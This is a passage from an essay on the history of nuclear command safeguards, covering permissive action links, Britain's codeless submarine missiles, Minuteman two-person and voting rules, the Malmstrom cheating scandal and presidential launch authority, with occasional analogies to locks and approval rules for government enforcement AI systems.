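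A permissive action link also provides no control once it is unlocked. Narang classes these links as negative control, meaning that they delay the people who possess a weapon until someone removes the restraint, after which those people have positive control. A headquarters that releases codes early in a crisis, for fear of losing the chance later, gives up its technical veto before deciding to fire. According to a second article in War on the Rocks, the danger of unauthorised launch is worse after a first limited nuclear strike, when leaders most need to limit the fighting.

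An AI system with encrypted weights has the same weakness. Suppose an interior ministry announces that nobody can run its surveillance model without a secret key, and leaves the key with the administrator who runs the model every day. The announcement would be true, but the ministry would have given up no control. Anyone assessing the lock would need to know where the key is normally kept, who may move it in an emergency, and whether anyone has to replace it afterwards.

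### Resistance and slow installation

Senior American officers strongly opposed the locks at first. According to Bellovin, they resented the suggestion that the American military could not be trusted, and they feared that a lock might stop a weapon from working when it was needed. That fear was reasonable in 1962, because the programme would rush development-quality equipment into live weapons. Wiesner answered that the devices were simple and that most of those concerned now agreed they would not reduce the weapons' inherent reliability. He conceded that a weapon would not work if the combination failed to arrive, so his answer may not have reassured officers at the front, who would have an unusable weapon in either case.

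Pressure from Congress and the president's order formally overcame the generals' objection. According to Bellovin, the generals came to accept the locks when they saw that they could place locked tactical weapons close to the front line with less risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them. The services therefore had more choice about where to send the weapons, even though the locks restricted the officers holding them.

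This bargain had a drawback that people debating reliability missed. Elliott argues that the locks removed an obstacle to deploying more weapons by making governments confident of their control. Papers from the National Security Archive show that Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told allied ministers in the late 1960s that 7,000 American nuclear weapons were deployed in NATO Europe. It is hard to judge how many of these the locks made possible, because NATO planned to rely on nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion anyway. But the mechanism is plausible and general. A safeguard that makes each weapon safer can increase the total risk if it leads people to keep more weapons in more exposed places. A government that trusts the locks on its enforcement AI might likewise give the system wider powers than it would give an unlocked one.

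Installation fell behind schedule almost from the start. On 13 November 1963, Kennedy (1963) asked the defence secretary and the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission for a summary of the safety rules for nuclear weapons and the procedures for permissive links. Option V was due to be complete in August 1964, but that July the Department of Defense's *Letter to McGeorge Bundy from the Deputy Secretary of Defense* (1964) gave the president's national security adviser a modified schedule, with requirements extending into 1966.

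The delay mattered in July 1974, when the military government in Greece backed a coup against the president of Cyprus and Turkey invaded the island. Greece and Turkey were both NATO members with American nuclear weapons on their soil. According to Bellovin, some American weapons in one of the two countries still had no lock, twelve years after Kennedy's order. He adds that the army and air force of one of the countries had apparently confronted each other over American weapons. His account is brief and does not establish which country it was, so it is weak evidence for the details. If it is right, part of an ally's armed forces was competing for the weapons, which is very close to the situation covered by Wiesner's fourth objective.

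Official assurances from the time do not resolve the matter. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, told the British foreign secretary by telephone that the nuclear weapons in Greece and Turkey "had been secured". He could have meant extra guards, removal to safer storage or locks.

Relations then got worse. The Department of Defense's *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld*, an official history, recounts that Greece withdrew its forces from NATO's military structure and that Turkey closed American intelligence sites after Congress cut off its military aid. At a White House meeting in August 1975, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Ford that the Turks had behaved responsibly, but that a couple of them had "wandered into these areas" during the takeover of American facilities. He presumably meant the weapons stores. If there was trouble, James Schlesinger, the defence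 secretary, planned to tell the Turkish government that there had been some mistake and to get the weapons out. He evidently did not think locks were enough reason to leave the weapons where they were.

The services took about two more years after the Cyprus crisis to finish fitting the locks. Bellovin reports that in 1981 half of the permissive action links in use were still mechanical combination locks, the simplest kind, which Wiesner had recommended as a stopgap.

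### Britain without coded locks

Britain insisted on a physical key for the American Thor missiles on its soil, but it never put a coded lock on its submarine missiles. Rear Admiral John Gower, who was responsible for nuclear policy at the Ministry of Defence, gives the official reasoning in *United Kingdom* (2019), an account of the British command system. He states that the system contains no permissive action links, physical or electronic, because of the policy of last resort.

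Under that policy, each new prime minister writes a letter to the captain of every missile submarine, with instructions to follow if a nuclear attack has destroyed the British government. The captain may open it only after a long series of checks. Britain is so small that one heavy attack could kill the prime minister, the nominated deputies and everyone else who might send a code. If launching required a code from London, an enemy could disarm the submarines by destroying the city, so each submarine carries everything it needs to launch.

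In normal conditions, the safeguard is procedural. After the prime minister issues an order, two authorised operators handle it at every stage. On the submarine, two officers other than the captain authenticate and decode it with two separate sets of cryptographic material. These checks establish whether an order is genuine, but they do not physically prevent a launch without one.

The arrangement became a public controversy in November 2007, when the BBC reported that a submarine's commander could in theory launch without a code from the prime minister. AFP's *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report* (2007) reported the ministry's reply that launching a Trident missile takes a coordinated effort by key individuals from a crew of 150, and that the submarine's command would first have to be satisfied that the prime minister had given the order. For these reasons, the ministry said,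 locks like those in other systems were "not relevant".

The number of people involved protects against a lone disturbed officer, which was Wiesner's first objective, but it is a much weaker protection against a captain and a few senior officers acting together. Most of the 150 would be keeping the submarine at the right depth or preparing the missiles on instructions from above, and few would see the order themselves. They also share a commander, unlike the two governments that held the keys to Thor. A lock whose code was kept ashore would have involved someone outside that chain of command, which the critics thought was missing.

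The last-resort argument is stronger, but it rules out only a lock that depends entirely on a code from London. Britain could put the code in a safe on board, to be opened with the prime minister's letter. The crew would then hold the code, so the lock would add only some delay, another witness and a broken seal for investigators to find. Wiesner's remark about custody applies in full. A country that wants its submarines to be able to fire after the government is dead has to leave that ability with the crew, and a lock can do little to change that.

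Britain was less unusual in this than the 2007 reports implied. Bellovin found that the United States added a use-control system to its submarine missiles only by 1997, so for most of the Cold War American submarines also depended on their crews. In 2005 Elliott still thought that an American crew could in theory conspire to launch without a code from outside, and the published record does not settle which of them was right. The Soviet Union also relied on people, but it split control between the military, the KGB and a political officer. Bellovin relates that when the United States offered it the lock technology in 1971, it declined, preferring "people watching people who watched still other people". Those watchers at least came from separate organisations, whereas a British captain and his officers all belonged to the Royal Navy.

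Britain's reliance on discipline also left it unclear how officers would treat an order they doubted. In comments beneath Gower's paper, Robert Forsyth, a former second-in-command of a Polaris submarine, disputed the claim that the military had no part in the decision. He recalled that he and his captain had agreed not to fire unless they had positive signs that Britain was under attack. If the BBC was still broadcasting normally, for example, they would pause, and might even break radio silence to ask about the order. Forsyth argued that a captain who turns his key is legally responsible for what follows and needs to know enough to make a moral choice.

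Gower was appalled by the agreement. He called it insubordination and wrote that it had left a "gaping hole" in the security of Britain and NATO. In his view, a captain who does not know the targets does not bear the responsibility that Forsyth described. Gower acknowledged that Forsyth, who was recalling events from decades earlier, might be reading later opinions back into them. But neither man doubted that two officers could have stopped a launch by refusing to take part.

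A coded lock would have let the prime minister stop the officers from firing on their own. The officers could still have used their own judgement and refused a prime minister's order, because somebody has to carry out the launch after the code is entered. If an AI system replaces the crew and the head of government holds the code, only the first of these controls remains.

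## Two-person crews and launch votes in the Minuteman force

The crews of Minuteman, the American long-range missile kept in underground silos, depend on people outside their own control room to launch, whereas a British missile submarine carries everything its officers need. Two officers in a buried launch centre have to act together, a second crew elsewhere normally has to do the same, and since 1977 all of them have needed a code that they do not hold. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger* counts 400 missiles of the current model in Montana, Nebraska and North Dakota. The crews all belong to one service and one chain of command, so the force is a good test of how much safety a government can get by having members of a single organisation watch each other.

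### The two-person concept

The Air Force calls its two-person rule the two-person concept. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) sets it out in wording that had barely changed since the 1993 instruction of the same name. The concept is meant to stop anyone acting alone from making a mistake or carrying out a forbidden procedure on a weapon, a weapon system or a certified critical component, such as a device that holds launch codes. Each unit marks out no-lone zones, where at least two authorised people must be present during any operation or task. As in the Air Force doctrine described earlier, each team member must be certified under the Personnel Reliability Program, know the task and its safety rules, and be able to detect a wrong act promptly. Members must also be trained in nuclear surety, which covers safety, security and control, and be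 formally assigned to the task.

A visitor who lacks these qualifications does not count as one of the two people. A repairman may enter a no-lone zone only with a full team as escort, because he could not check the actions of a lone officer. Team members must immediately stop any incorrect procedure and then report it.

A violation occurs when someone alone in such a zone has a chance to interfere with or damage a weapon, system or component, even if they touch nothing. Losing sight of a colleague for a moment is not a violation if the colleague had no chance to do harm. In a team of three or more, one person may use a lavatory inside the zone if it gives no access to the equipment and the others know where that person is. A supervisor can usually establish whether someone had a chance to do harm, which is much easier than establishing intent.

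The 2013 instruction allows a deviation only if the safety rules for a particular weapon system authorise it or an emergency immediately threatens people's safety or a weapon's security. Exercises of the war plan do not count as emergencies. Presumably a fire in a launch centre would count, but an international crisis alone would not.

Several smaller provisions are meant to keep the two people independent. The guard who controls entry to a zone may not form a team with someone inside it, and two people with only interim certification may not form a team. Whoever keeps the tamper-evident seals may not install them.

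The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), which replaced the 2013 instruction, keeps the emergency exception and adds a procedure for maintenance at launch centres. A guard and the repair team may each know the combination to only one of two padlocks, and the team checks a seal's serial number with someone off-site. The instruction also bars anyone with "Sigma 14" access from a team that could reach a weapon. Sigma 14 is the Department of Energy's category for information about how someone might set off a weapon without authority.

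### From the order to the key turn

The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes a launch from Delta One, a Cold War launch centre that is now a museum. The chain starts with the president's order, which reaches the centre as a coded message over a loudspeaker. The crew's part then goes as follows:

1. The two officers check that the message is authentic.
2. They unlock a small red safe above the deputy commander's panel and take out two launch keys, one for each console.
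3. They strap themselves into their chairs. The commander reads out the codes, and the deputy checks and repeats them.
4. They turn their keys in unison. The switches at Delta One were 12 feet apart, too far for one person to reach both.
5. When a second vote arrives from outside, explosive gas generators push open the 80-ton silo doors and the missiles leave.

The crew would have finished in less than five minutes. This account omits a step, probably because it is harder to show to visitors. Wiese explains in the Air Force article *The myth of the big red button* that the crew must first enable the missile with a code, a step one officer compares to cocking a pistol. Turning the keys has no effect until the crew has done this.

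The distance between the switches was a weaker safeguard than it looked. In *When your security is too secure*, Bellovin (2025) reports having read that every launch officer independently worked out how one person could turn both keys with improvised equipment. This is hearsay, and the trick still required the other officer to be absent, asleep or unable to resist. On the consoles the Air Force installed in the mid-1990s, the officers sit side by side and must turn a key and three other switches simultaneously, which one person does not have enough hands to do.

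### Votes to launch and votes to stop

A key turn sends a vote to the missiles. According to the 20th Air Force's *Mighty Ninety demonstrates weapon system reliability*, a crew can direct its vote to any number of the missiles in its squadron, and two different votes enable a launch. A squadron has fifty missiles and five launch centres, each mainly responsible for ten missiles. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles* notes that the second vote can also come from an airborne command post. Excluding the aircraft, the threshold for a launch is votes from two of the five centres.

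Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a leading researcher on nuclear command, described an exception in a letter printed in Arms Control Wonk's *Blair on The Ever-Ready Nuclear Misileer* (2008). A single crew's vote could launch all fifty missiles if that crew's launch centre were the only one to survive an attack, or if the other crews did not inhibit the launch by sending a command to cancel the pending vote. The missiles must therefore wait for a time after a lone vote before they fire, to give the other crews a chance to cancel it.

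This contradicts the officer who told Wiese that "one crew can't launch by themselves". Blair had left the Air Force in 1974 and the equipment has changed since, but his account makes sense of the design. If an attack left one centre standing and no aircraft in reach, a strict two-vote rule would make fifty missiles useless. It also gives the power to inhibit an obvious purpose, since there must be something for the other crews to stop. The two accounts together give the following rules:

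| Votes to launch | Response of the other centres | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One | Another centre also votes to launch | Launch |
| One | Another centre inhibits | No launch |
| One | None | Launch after a delay, according to Blair |
| Several | One centre tries to inhibit | The voting centres override it |

The arrangement combines a threshold to start a launch with a veto to stop one. The threshold prevents a single crew from launching quickly, and the veto lets one alert crew elsewhere stop a slow attempt. But silence counts as consent. Blair listed reasons why other crews might stay silent when they should object, including confusion, negligence, sabotage and doubt about whether the order was valid. A crew might also be asleep with its alarm switched off.

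A single fault could cut off all five centres from their missiles. In October 2010, fifty missiles at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with their crews. Cronk (2010), in *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say*, reported that the break lasted nearly 45 minutes and that the Air Force said the public was never in danger. Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010) cited press reports that blamed a power failure and said the officers in their bunkers could no longer communicate with the missiles. The Air Force was probably right about the danger, because the fault that prevented crews from inhibiting a launch also prevented them from ordering one, but while it lasted, five centres gave no more protection than one.

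The power to inhibit a launch does not work against the president either. Wiese explains that several centres can override one that tries to stop an authorised launch, and that if every crew on the ground were compromised, an aircraft could send the launch commands instead. A crew that thought an order unlawful could refuse to turn its keys, but the missiles would still launch if two other crews obeyed. The Personnel Reliability Program makes refusal even rarer. Officers told Wiese that it removes both people who might launch without orders and people who would be less likely to turn their keys when ordered. The screening that protects against a rogue officer therefore also weakens the human check on a ruler, which Forethought fears AI would remove altogether. If a government copied the Minuteman rules for its enforcement AI, with five approval offices and two votes needed to act, its leader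 could still act as long as two offices obeyed.

### The eight zeros

The enabling code should have prevented any number of crews from launching without a message from higher command, but whether it did so before 1977 is disputed. Blair (2004), in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, claimed that Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, had quietly set the code to eight zeros. He had served with the missiles in the early 1970s, when crews following the launch checklist had to check that nobody had accidentally dialled in any digit other than zero. When Blair told Robert McNamara, who believed he had personally seen to the locks as defence secretary, McNamara replied that he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged".

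Ten years later the House Armed Services Committee asked whether this was true. According to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014), the military answered that a code of eight zeros had "never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile.

Blair (2015) replied by citing the Air Force's own manuals. In the June 1973 edition, the eight code wheels on the enabling panel were set to zero under normal conditions, and the launch checklist required a crew member to turn one switch but not to enter a code. The March 1978 edition added a step in which the crew dials in an unlock code. Blair also quoted Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, according to which the command needed to end each centre's "independent launch capability" by removing the enabling code from the building. A new panel would work only with a code sent in the launch order.

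The official history is the best evidence, because Strategic Air Command's own historians wrote it at the time and had no reason to embarrass the command. It shows that until 1977 each crew had everything it needed to enable the missiles, but it does not quite prove that the code was eight zeros. According to the 1973 manual, as Blair quotes it, turning the switch made a "secure code" available to the launch equipment. The panel may therefore have stored a different number, and the wheels may just have rested at zero. In that case the denial to Congress was literally true but left out the important fact that the crews needed no secret from anyone else.

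Steven Bellovin thought that Blair had confused two devices. Bellovin (2004) points out in *The secret code is 00000000* that a permissive action link is part of the weapon and lies inside its tamper-resistant barrier. The Minuteman panel belonged to a use-control system, which governs the missile that carries the weapon. Someone who took the warhead off its missile would have left that system behind and had only the warhead's other safety mechanisms to overcome. Those mechanisms detect signs of a real flight, such as high acceleration followed by free fall, which Bellovin thought a thief could presumably imitate.

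The distinction also matters because the two devices had different purposes. Kennedy's locks of 1962 were for weapons in Europe that an ally or an invading army might seize. Bellovin later described the coded switches on missiles in the United States as a technical control over the launch officers themselves. A code of zeros that every launch officer knew could not provide that control. Bellovin's correction therefore shows that the failure was in a device other than the permissive action link, but the substance of Blair's complaint still stands.

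According to the official history, the 1977 change came from an effort to save money. Strategic Air Command wanted to employ fewer crews, who would have to go on duty more often, so it decided to let one officer sleep during a shift. That would leave a single officer awake beside a working launch panel, so the command took the code out of the centre to compensate. Blair had at first connected the change with his own campaign, which included letters to the Air Force, approaches to Congress and a 1977 article on terrorism. He also says that crews had already been sleeping on duty, in breach of the two-person rule.

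For years, McNamara, the civilian head of the Defense Department, was wrong about the locks, and the command they were meant to restrain was setting them. A court or legislature with a key to an enforcement system would be in the same position unless it could send its own engineers to test whether the system would run without a valid code.

### Cheating at Malmstrom

Launch officers share much of their training with the colleagues they watch. *Missile Combat Crew Selection Training and Duties* (University of Arkansas Press, 2016) describes trainees at Vandenberg in California going through 25 to 30 simulator sessions, which ranged from reporting a fault to launching a whole squadron. Once at a base, crews train together every month, and commanders teach their deputies on the job. A deputy may therefore learn what counts as normal from the commander whose mistakes he is supposed to catch.

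In January 2014 the Air Force announced that launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had shared the answers to a monthly proficiency exam, in some cases by text message. The number of officers implicated rose from 34 to 92 by the end of the month, out of about 190 launch officers at the base and about 500 in the whole force. Senior officers believed that some 40 had cheated and that most of the others had known about it and kept quiet. If the base had paired its officers at random, nearly a quarter of its crews would have had two implicated officers.

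The pass mark was 90 per cent, but commanders considered the scores when deciding promotions, and officers came to think they needed 100. Deborah Lee James, the air force secretary, concluded that they had cheated to get perfect marks rather than just to pass. When the Air Force retested almost the entire force that month, about 96 per cent passed, which supports her conclusion. In March the Air Force removed nine commanders at Malmstrom, and the colonel in charge of the missile wing resigned.

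The scandal shows a failure of reporting. The two-person concept relies on people reporting wrong acts they see, but dozens of officers certified as reliable had seen the cheating and said nothing. Investigators from outside the crews came across it during a separate drug inquiry. The scandal does not show that any crew was close to launching a missile without orders. Copying an exam answer is far less serious, and a corrupt crew would still have lacked the enabling code.

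Crews also broke rules while on duty. *Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, recounts two cases in 2013, one at Minot in North Dakota and one at Malmstrom, in which crews deliberately left the blast door of their launch centre open while one officer slept. The rules allowed one officer to nap only with the door shut. The Air Force gave both officers in each crew administrative punishment, so it evidently held the sleeping officer responsible as well as the one who was awake. Blair cites a list of nearly 1,500 reportable incidents with Air Force nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013, some of them intentional breaches of safety rules. The total means little by itself, because it includes mechanical faults and because a service that reports conscientiously will have a longer list.

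### Sagan's case against adding guards

Ten years before Malmstrom, the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan explained why a second or third watcher may add less safety than expected. His article *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) asked whether adding guards at nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001 would make the sites safer. He argued that more guards could make security worse, for three reasons.

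Extra guards help most when they fail for different reasons, but guards who share training, managers and incentives may all fail together, which is known as common-cause failure. Malmstrom is a good example of shared incentives. One exam policy put the same pressure on every officer at the base, including the second person in each crew and the crews at other launch centres. Each new guard also gains access and could turn out to be a traitor. Two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards killed her in 1984.

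Sagan also expected shirking, since people take less care when they think someone else will catch a mistake. The evidence for shirking is less clear. The officers who knew about the cheating and did not report it may have assumed that somebody else would, but loyalty to friends or fear for their own careers would explain their silence just as well. The sleeping crews are a better example, especially if Blair is right that the officer on watch sometimes dozed off too. Crews could shirk in a similar way under the voting system, because four of them can each notice a suspicious vote and leave the inhibit command to the other three.

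The remaining danger is that an organisation becomes overconfident in its safeguards and takes more risk. The previous section gave one example, Elliott's argument that coded locks encouraged governments to deploy more weapons. Strategic Air Command made a similar trade in 1977, when it installed a better lock and then reduced its crews and let them sleep. The trade was probably a good one, because a tired officer had been a poor safeguard, whereas a missing code stops even two determined people. Sagan's argument would apply more strongly to an organisation that relaxed its rules without noticing, but the 1977 history shows that the command knew what it was giving up.

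The defence of redundancy draws on an engineering principle that several unreliable parts can make a reliable whole if they fail independently. Even partly independent parts give some benefit. Martin Landau, another political scientist, applied the idea to government in 1969. He defended overlapping agencies against reformers who saw only waste, and counted the American separation of powers as useful redundancy. On this view, Malmstrom supports using different kinds of safeguard. The cheating involved a large share of the launch officers, but it could not produce an enabling code, and it did not corrupt the investigators who found it. Sagan could accept most of this, since he never claimed that redundancy always fails.

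The defenders can also point out that no unauthorised launch is publicly known in more than sixty years of Minuteman operations. But if hardly anyone has tried, this is weak evidence that the safeguards would stop someone who did.

The voting rules show why the number of guards is a poor measure of whether a system is more or less secure. If the Air Force added a sixth launch centre to a squadron and kept the threshold at two votes, the missiles would be more likely to still work after an attack, and one more crew could object to a rogue vote. But a conspiracy between two crews would also be more likely with six crews than with five. Raising the threshold to three would make a conspiracy harder and a legitimate launch less certain. Neither change would help much if all the crews worked under the same pressure to hide their faults.

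After the cheating scandal at Malmstrom, the Air Force made the monthly exams pass or fail, so officers gained nothing from a perfect score. This removed an incentive to cheat that was shared by all the officers who were meant to check one another. Adding another officer to each launch centre would not have removed it.

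## One person at the top: authenticating a presidential order

The members of a Minuteman crew have to act in pairs, and a second crew normally has to agree, but the president alone decides whether to order a launch. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, traces this rule to a handwritten note by George Marshall, the army's chief of staff. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Marshall learned that a third atomic bomb would be ready in about a week. He replied that nobody was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President".

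President Truman had played little part in ordering the first two atomic attacks. The secretary of war and the army's chief of staff approved the directive to bomb Hiroshima, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, later described Truman's role as "one of noninterference". Truman took control to stop the bombing. He kept it because the weapons had no locks and he did not trust the armed forces to hold back. In July 1948 he told his defence secretary that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one, and two months later the National Security Council made the president's control formal policy. The rule therefore began as a restraint on the use of nuclear weapons. Its defenders now argue mainly that one person can order retaliation faster than a group can.

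### From the president to the crews

Peter Feaver told a Senate committee in 2017 that a launch order could begin in two ways: the military wakes up the president, or the president wakes up the military. The procedures grew up around the first case, a surprise attack. Knight-Boyle reconstructs them from interviews and published accounts, and Blair, Philippe and Weiner (2020), in *Right of Launch*, describe how the president identifies himself. In outline, an order would go as follows:

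1. Satellites detect the heat of a missile launch. Warning teams in Colorado and at Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, judge how likely an attack is and alert steadily more senior people. In a massive attack they would probably bring in the president at once.
2. The president joins an emergency conference with whichever advisers the staff can reach, normally including the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the head of Strategic Command. If he wants to discuss a nuclear strike, the officer in charge of the Pentagon's command centre opens a formal decision conference.
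3. He chooses from a book of prepared strikes in the "football", a briefcase that a military aide carries near him at all times. If there is time, he can ask for a new plan. He can also do nothing.
4. The duty officer at the command centre reads out a sequence of letters, and the president gives the matching response from a plastic card known as the biscuit.
5. The command centre turns the order into an Emergency Action Message, reportedly about 150 characters long, which contains the strike plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the weapons. This could take one minute.
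6. The crews compare the authentication codes with a sealed card from their own safe. If the codes match, land-based missiles could leave about two minutes after the order arrives, and submarine missiles after about fifteen.

A missile from Russia would take about thirty minutes to arrive. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates that the president would have less than ten of those minutes to take in the information and decide.

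The command centre uses the biscuit to check that the president is speaking, and the crew uses the card in the safe to check that the message came through the proper channel. Neither check tests whether the president has a good reason for the order. The biscuit is also imperfect proof of identity, because it proves only that the speaker has it. Bill Clinton reportedly lost his for months. After Ronald Reagan was shot in 1981, hospital staff threw his away with his clothes, and the FBI found it in a bin. Losing the biscuit made it harder to give a genuine order, and would have helped an impostor only if he had found it and got through to the command centre.

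### The veto the defence secretary does not have

The defence secretary does not have to confirm the president's order, though many people believe otherwise. In January 2024 it emerged that Lloyd Austin, then defence secretary, had gone into hospital without promptly telling the White House. Lawfare's podcast episode *Nuclear Launch Authority in Myth and Reality* notes that elected representatives then made comments showing that they misunderstood the chain of command for a nuclear strike.

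The two-person rule does not apply to the president, but it is easy to assume that it does because it applies almost everywhere below him. According to War on the Rocks, many other nuclear-armed countries give a civilian defence chief or the head of the general staff an important part in authorising nuclear use. Until 2002 the Pentagon also used the term "National Command Authority" for the president and the defence secretary together. The secretary has a large role before any crisis, because he prepares the guidance from which military planners develop the strike options.

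The defence secretary has no formal role in the order itself. *President and Bomb*, an article that argues for giving him one, points out that officials merely assume the president will consult his advisers, and that the president can leave the secretary out.

 The Congressional Research Service states that the president needs no one's concurrence, and that neither the military nor Congress can overrule him.

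Published accounts differ on who handles a presidential order after the president gives it. In *Loose Cannons* (Blair, 2020), the order goes from the Pentagon's command centre directly to the crews. In the Congressional Research Service's account, Strategic Command also receives the order and carries it out. The difference matters because the head of Strategic Command would know enough about the situation to question an order, but in Blair's account the order would not need to go through him.

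### Harold Hering's question

In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major who had rescued downed pilots in Vietnam, was training to be a missile launch officer. According to Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?*, he asked his teacher after class how he could know that an order to launch his missiles "came from a sane president". He had assumed that checks and balances prevented one man from ordering a launch on a whim. The Air Force discharged him in 1975.

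The Air Force had a serious reason to worry about officers who wanted to judge orders for themselves. If every crew did so, the deterrent would depend on the private opinions of hundreds of junior officers, and elected leaders would have less control over the weapons. But Hering asked whether anyone checked the president's decision, and an officer could want to know that and still be willing to turn his key.

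Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011) calls it a question with no good answer, which seems right for the crew. Officers in an underground launch centre do not know why the president gave the order or whether an attack is coming. Feaver told the Senate that they presume an order is legal if it reaches them through the chain of command.

Any real check on the president has to come from the few senior officers who hear from him directly. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that if a president called without warning and asked for a nuclear strike, these officers should say they needed more information and bring in other advisers. They would also have a legal duty to refuse an unlawful order. "You can't just start a nuclear war because you feel like it," said Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner for the Joint Chiefs.

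Blair thought a president might well get officers to carry out an illegal order, especially if he chose a prepared strike against Russia, China or North Korea. Prepared strikes seem the more worrying case because military lawyers review them in advance. An officer could easily take that review as evidence that the order was lawful, although the lawyers could not have known the circumstances in which a president would give it. Kehler called it implausible that officers would simply comply with an illegal order, but did not say it was impossible.

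The law may not help an officer who hesitates. Under military law, disobeying a lawful order can bring up to five years' confinement in peacetime and death in wartime. A legal analysis in Lawfare argues that a launch order would be lawful because no domestic law limits the president's constitutional power to use this kind of force. Knight-Boyle finds considerable ambiguity about a first strike outside a declared war. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

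Objecting to an order is even harder in wartime. Weaver was not very worried about a president who went mad in peacetime, but he saw little protection against one who was "erratic in a war". A wartime president could argue, for example, that a strike that killed seven million Russian civilians was proportionate because it would save 170 million Americans. He would have to show that it would save them, but the officers judging his case would not be lawyers and might have very little time.

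### Schlesinger in 1974 and Milley in 2021

Within about a year of Hering's question, Defence Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly had similar doubts. In 1974, as Richard Nixon's presidency collapsed, Schlesinger is said to have told military officials to check with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before acting on a nuclear order from Nixon.

The evidence for this is thin. Knight-Boyle relies on a newspaper obituary of Schlesinger from 2014, forty years after the event, and no written instruction seems to have become public. Accounts differ on who was involved. Blair described a "cabal" that included White House chief of staff Alexander Haig and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Whitlark (2019), in *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?*, adds a senator to the two secretaries and considers their legal authority questionable. The accounts agree that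 senior officials tried to put themselves between Nixon and the weapons. Nobody knows whether this would have worked, because Nixon never ordered a nuclear launch.

The actions of General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs during the last months of Donald Trump's first term, are better documented. Milley called his Chinese counterpart to reassure him that the United States was not planning to attack China. After the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, he also spoke to officers in the nuclear command system about launch procedures. He defended both actions before Congress that September.

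Accounts differ on what Milley was asking of the officers. Knight-Boyle writes that he advised them to call him if the president gave a nuclear order, which sounds like an attempt to add a check. Milley described a more modest role in a memorandum to Congress. He wrote that he belonged to the "chain of communication" but not the chain of command, and that he would join a decision conference to help authenticate an order and make sure the president was "fully informed". On that account, he was reminding the officers of a procedure that already included him. But the president can order a launch without the chairman's agreement, so a chairman who insisted on joining the call could still only advise and delay.

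Both episodes depended on officers choosing to follow an instruction they had no obligation to obey. If they had followed it against the president's wishes, the military would have been overruling an elected leader, the danger Truman's rule was supposed to prevent. Betts and Waxman (2017), in *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*, conclude that military disobedience without clear legal backing is an unreliable safeguard and sets a bad constitutional precedent.

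### Authority given in advance

Dwight Eisenhower worried about the opposite problem, that a president might be dead or out of reach when the country needed an order. In April 1956 he allowed air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. In 1957 he gave the wider authorisation described earlier, and in 1959 he approved detailed instructions. Certain commanders could then order nuclear use in response to a major attack if they had no time to consult the president or could not reach him.

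Eisenhower helped draft the instructions because he feared giving commanders too much freedom. Advisers to his successor, John F. Kennedy, thought the instructions still gave commanders too much. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy warned Kennedy that, if the Russians made a large military move and the president was out of contact, a commander in the field might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy nevertheless left the instructions in place.

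From 1957 to 1968, a set of standing orders code-named Furtherance provided for a full nuclear response if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. The response would target both the Soviet Union and China, even if only one of them had attacked. In October 1968, all the advisers who met Lyndon Johnson to discuss the orders recommended changing them. Johnson revised them so that commanders would answer a conventional attack with conventional forces only.

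Later presidents cut back the remaining authority as warning and communications improved. The last known formal delegation, which let the head of North American air defence use low-yield weapons under strict conditions, ended in 1992. Knight-Boyle concludes that the practice has stopped, but outsiders cannot be certain because the policies are still heavily classified.

A president could also give authority away during a war. Blair and colleagues describe a hypothetical president who orders a limited strike just before leaving the White House by helicopter. Fearing that communications may fail, he also approves follow-up strikes, or releases a universal code that unlocks every missile. Crews and headquarters would then hold codes for attacks he might never have chosen. If he changed his mind, installing new codes at a missile base would often take a full day, and submarines might need days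 or weeks to return to port for theirs.

### Proposals for a second consent

Most reformers accept that the president must be able to retaliate alone, and focus on orders to use nuclear weapons first. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have repeatedly introduced a bill to bar the president from launching a nuclear first strike without a declaration of war from Congress that expressly authorises it. Representative Scott Peters introduced a narrower bill in May 2025. Betts and Waxman would have the defence secretary certify that an order came from the president, and the attorney general certify that it was legal. The Arms Control Association describes another proposal, under which the president would need the agreement of the next two people in the line of succession.

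| Proposal | Whose agreement the president would need | Could he dismiss them? |
|---|---|---|
| Markey-Lieu bill | Congress | No |
| Peters bill | The defence secretary, who would certify to Congress that the order was valid and legal | Yes |
| Betts and Waxman | The defence secretary and the attorney general, or people they designate | Yes |
| Agreement of successors | The vice president and the speaker of the House of Representatives | No |

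The last column matters most for a separation of powers. A president could replace an attorney general who refused to certify an order, but Betts and Waxman's plan would still have some value, because a dismissal takes time and other people would notice it. The plan would also give officers a legal reason to wait for the missing certificate, so they would no longer have to either obey or mutiny.

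Betts and Waxman also argue that their plan would sometimes strengthen a president's control. At present, officers might refuse a justified order because they doubt that it is genuine or think it immoral. Two certificates would give them more reason to trust it. The defence secretary's certificate would also protect against a rogue aide with the nuclear football or hackers who inserted a false order, though Betts and Waxman consider both threats unlikely.

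### Speed, deterrence and the constitution

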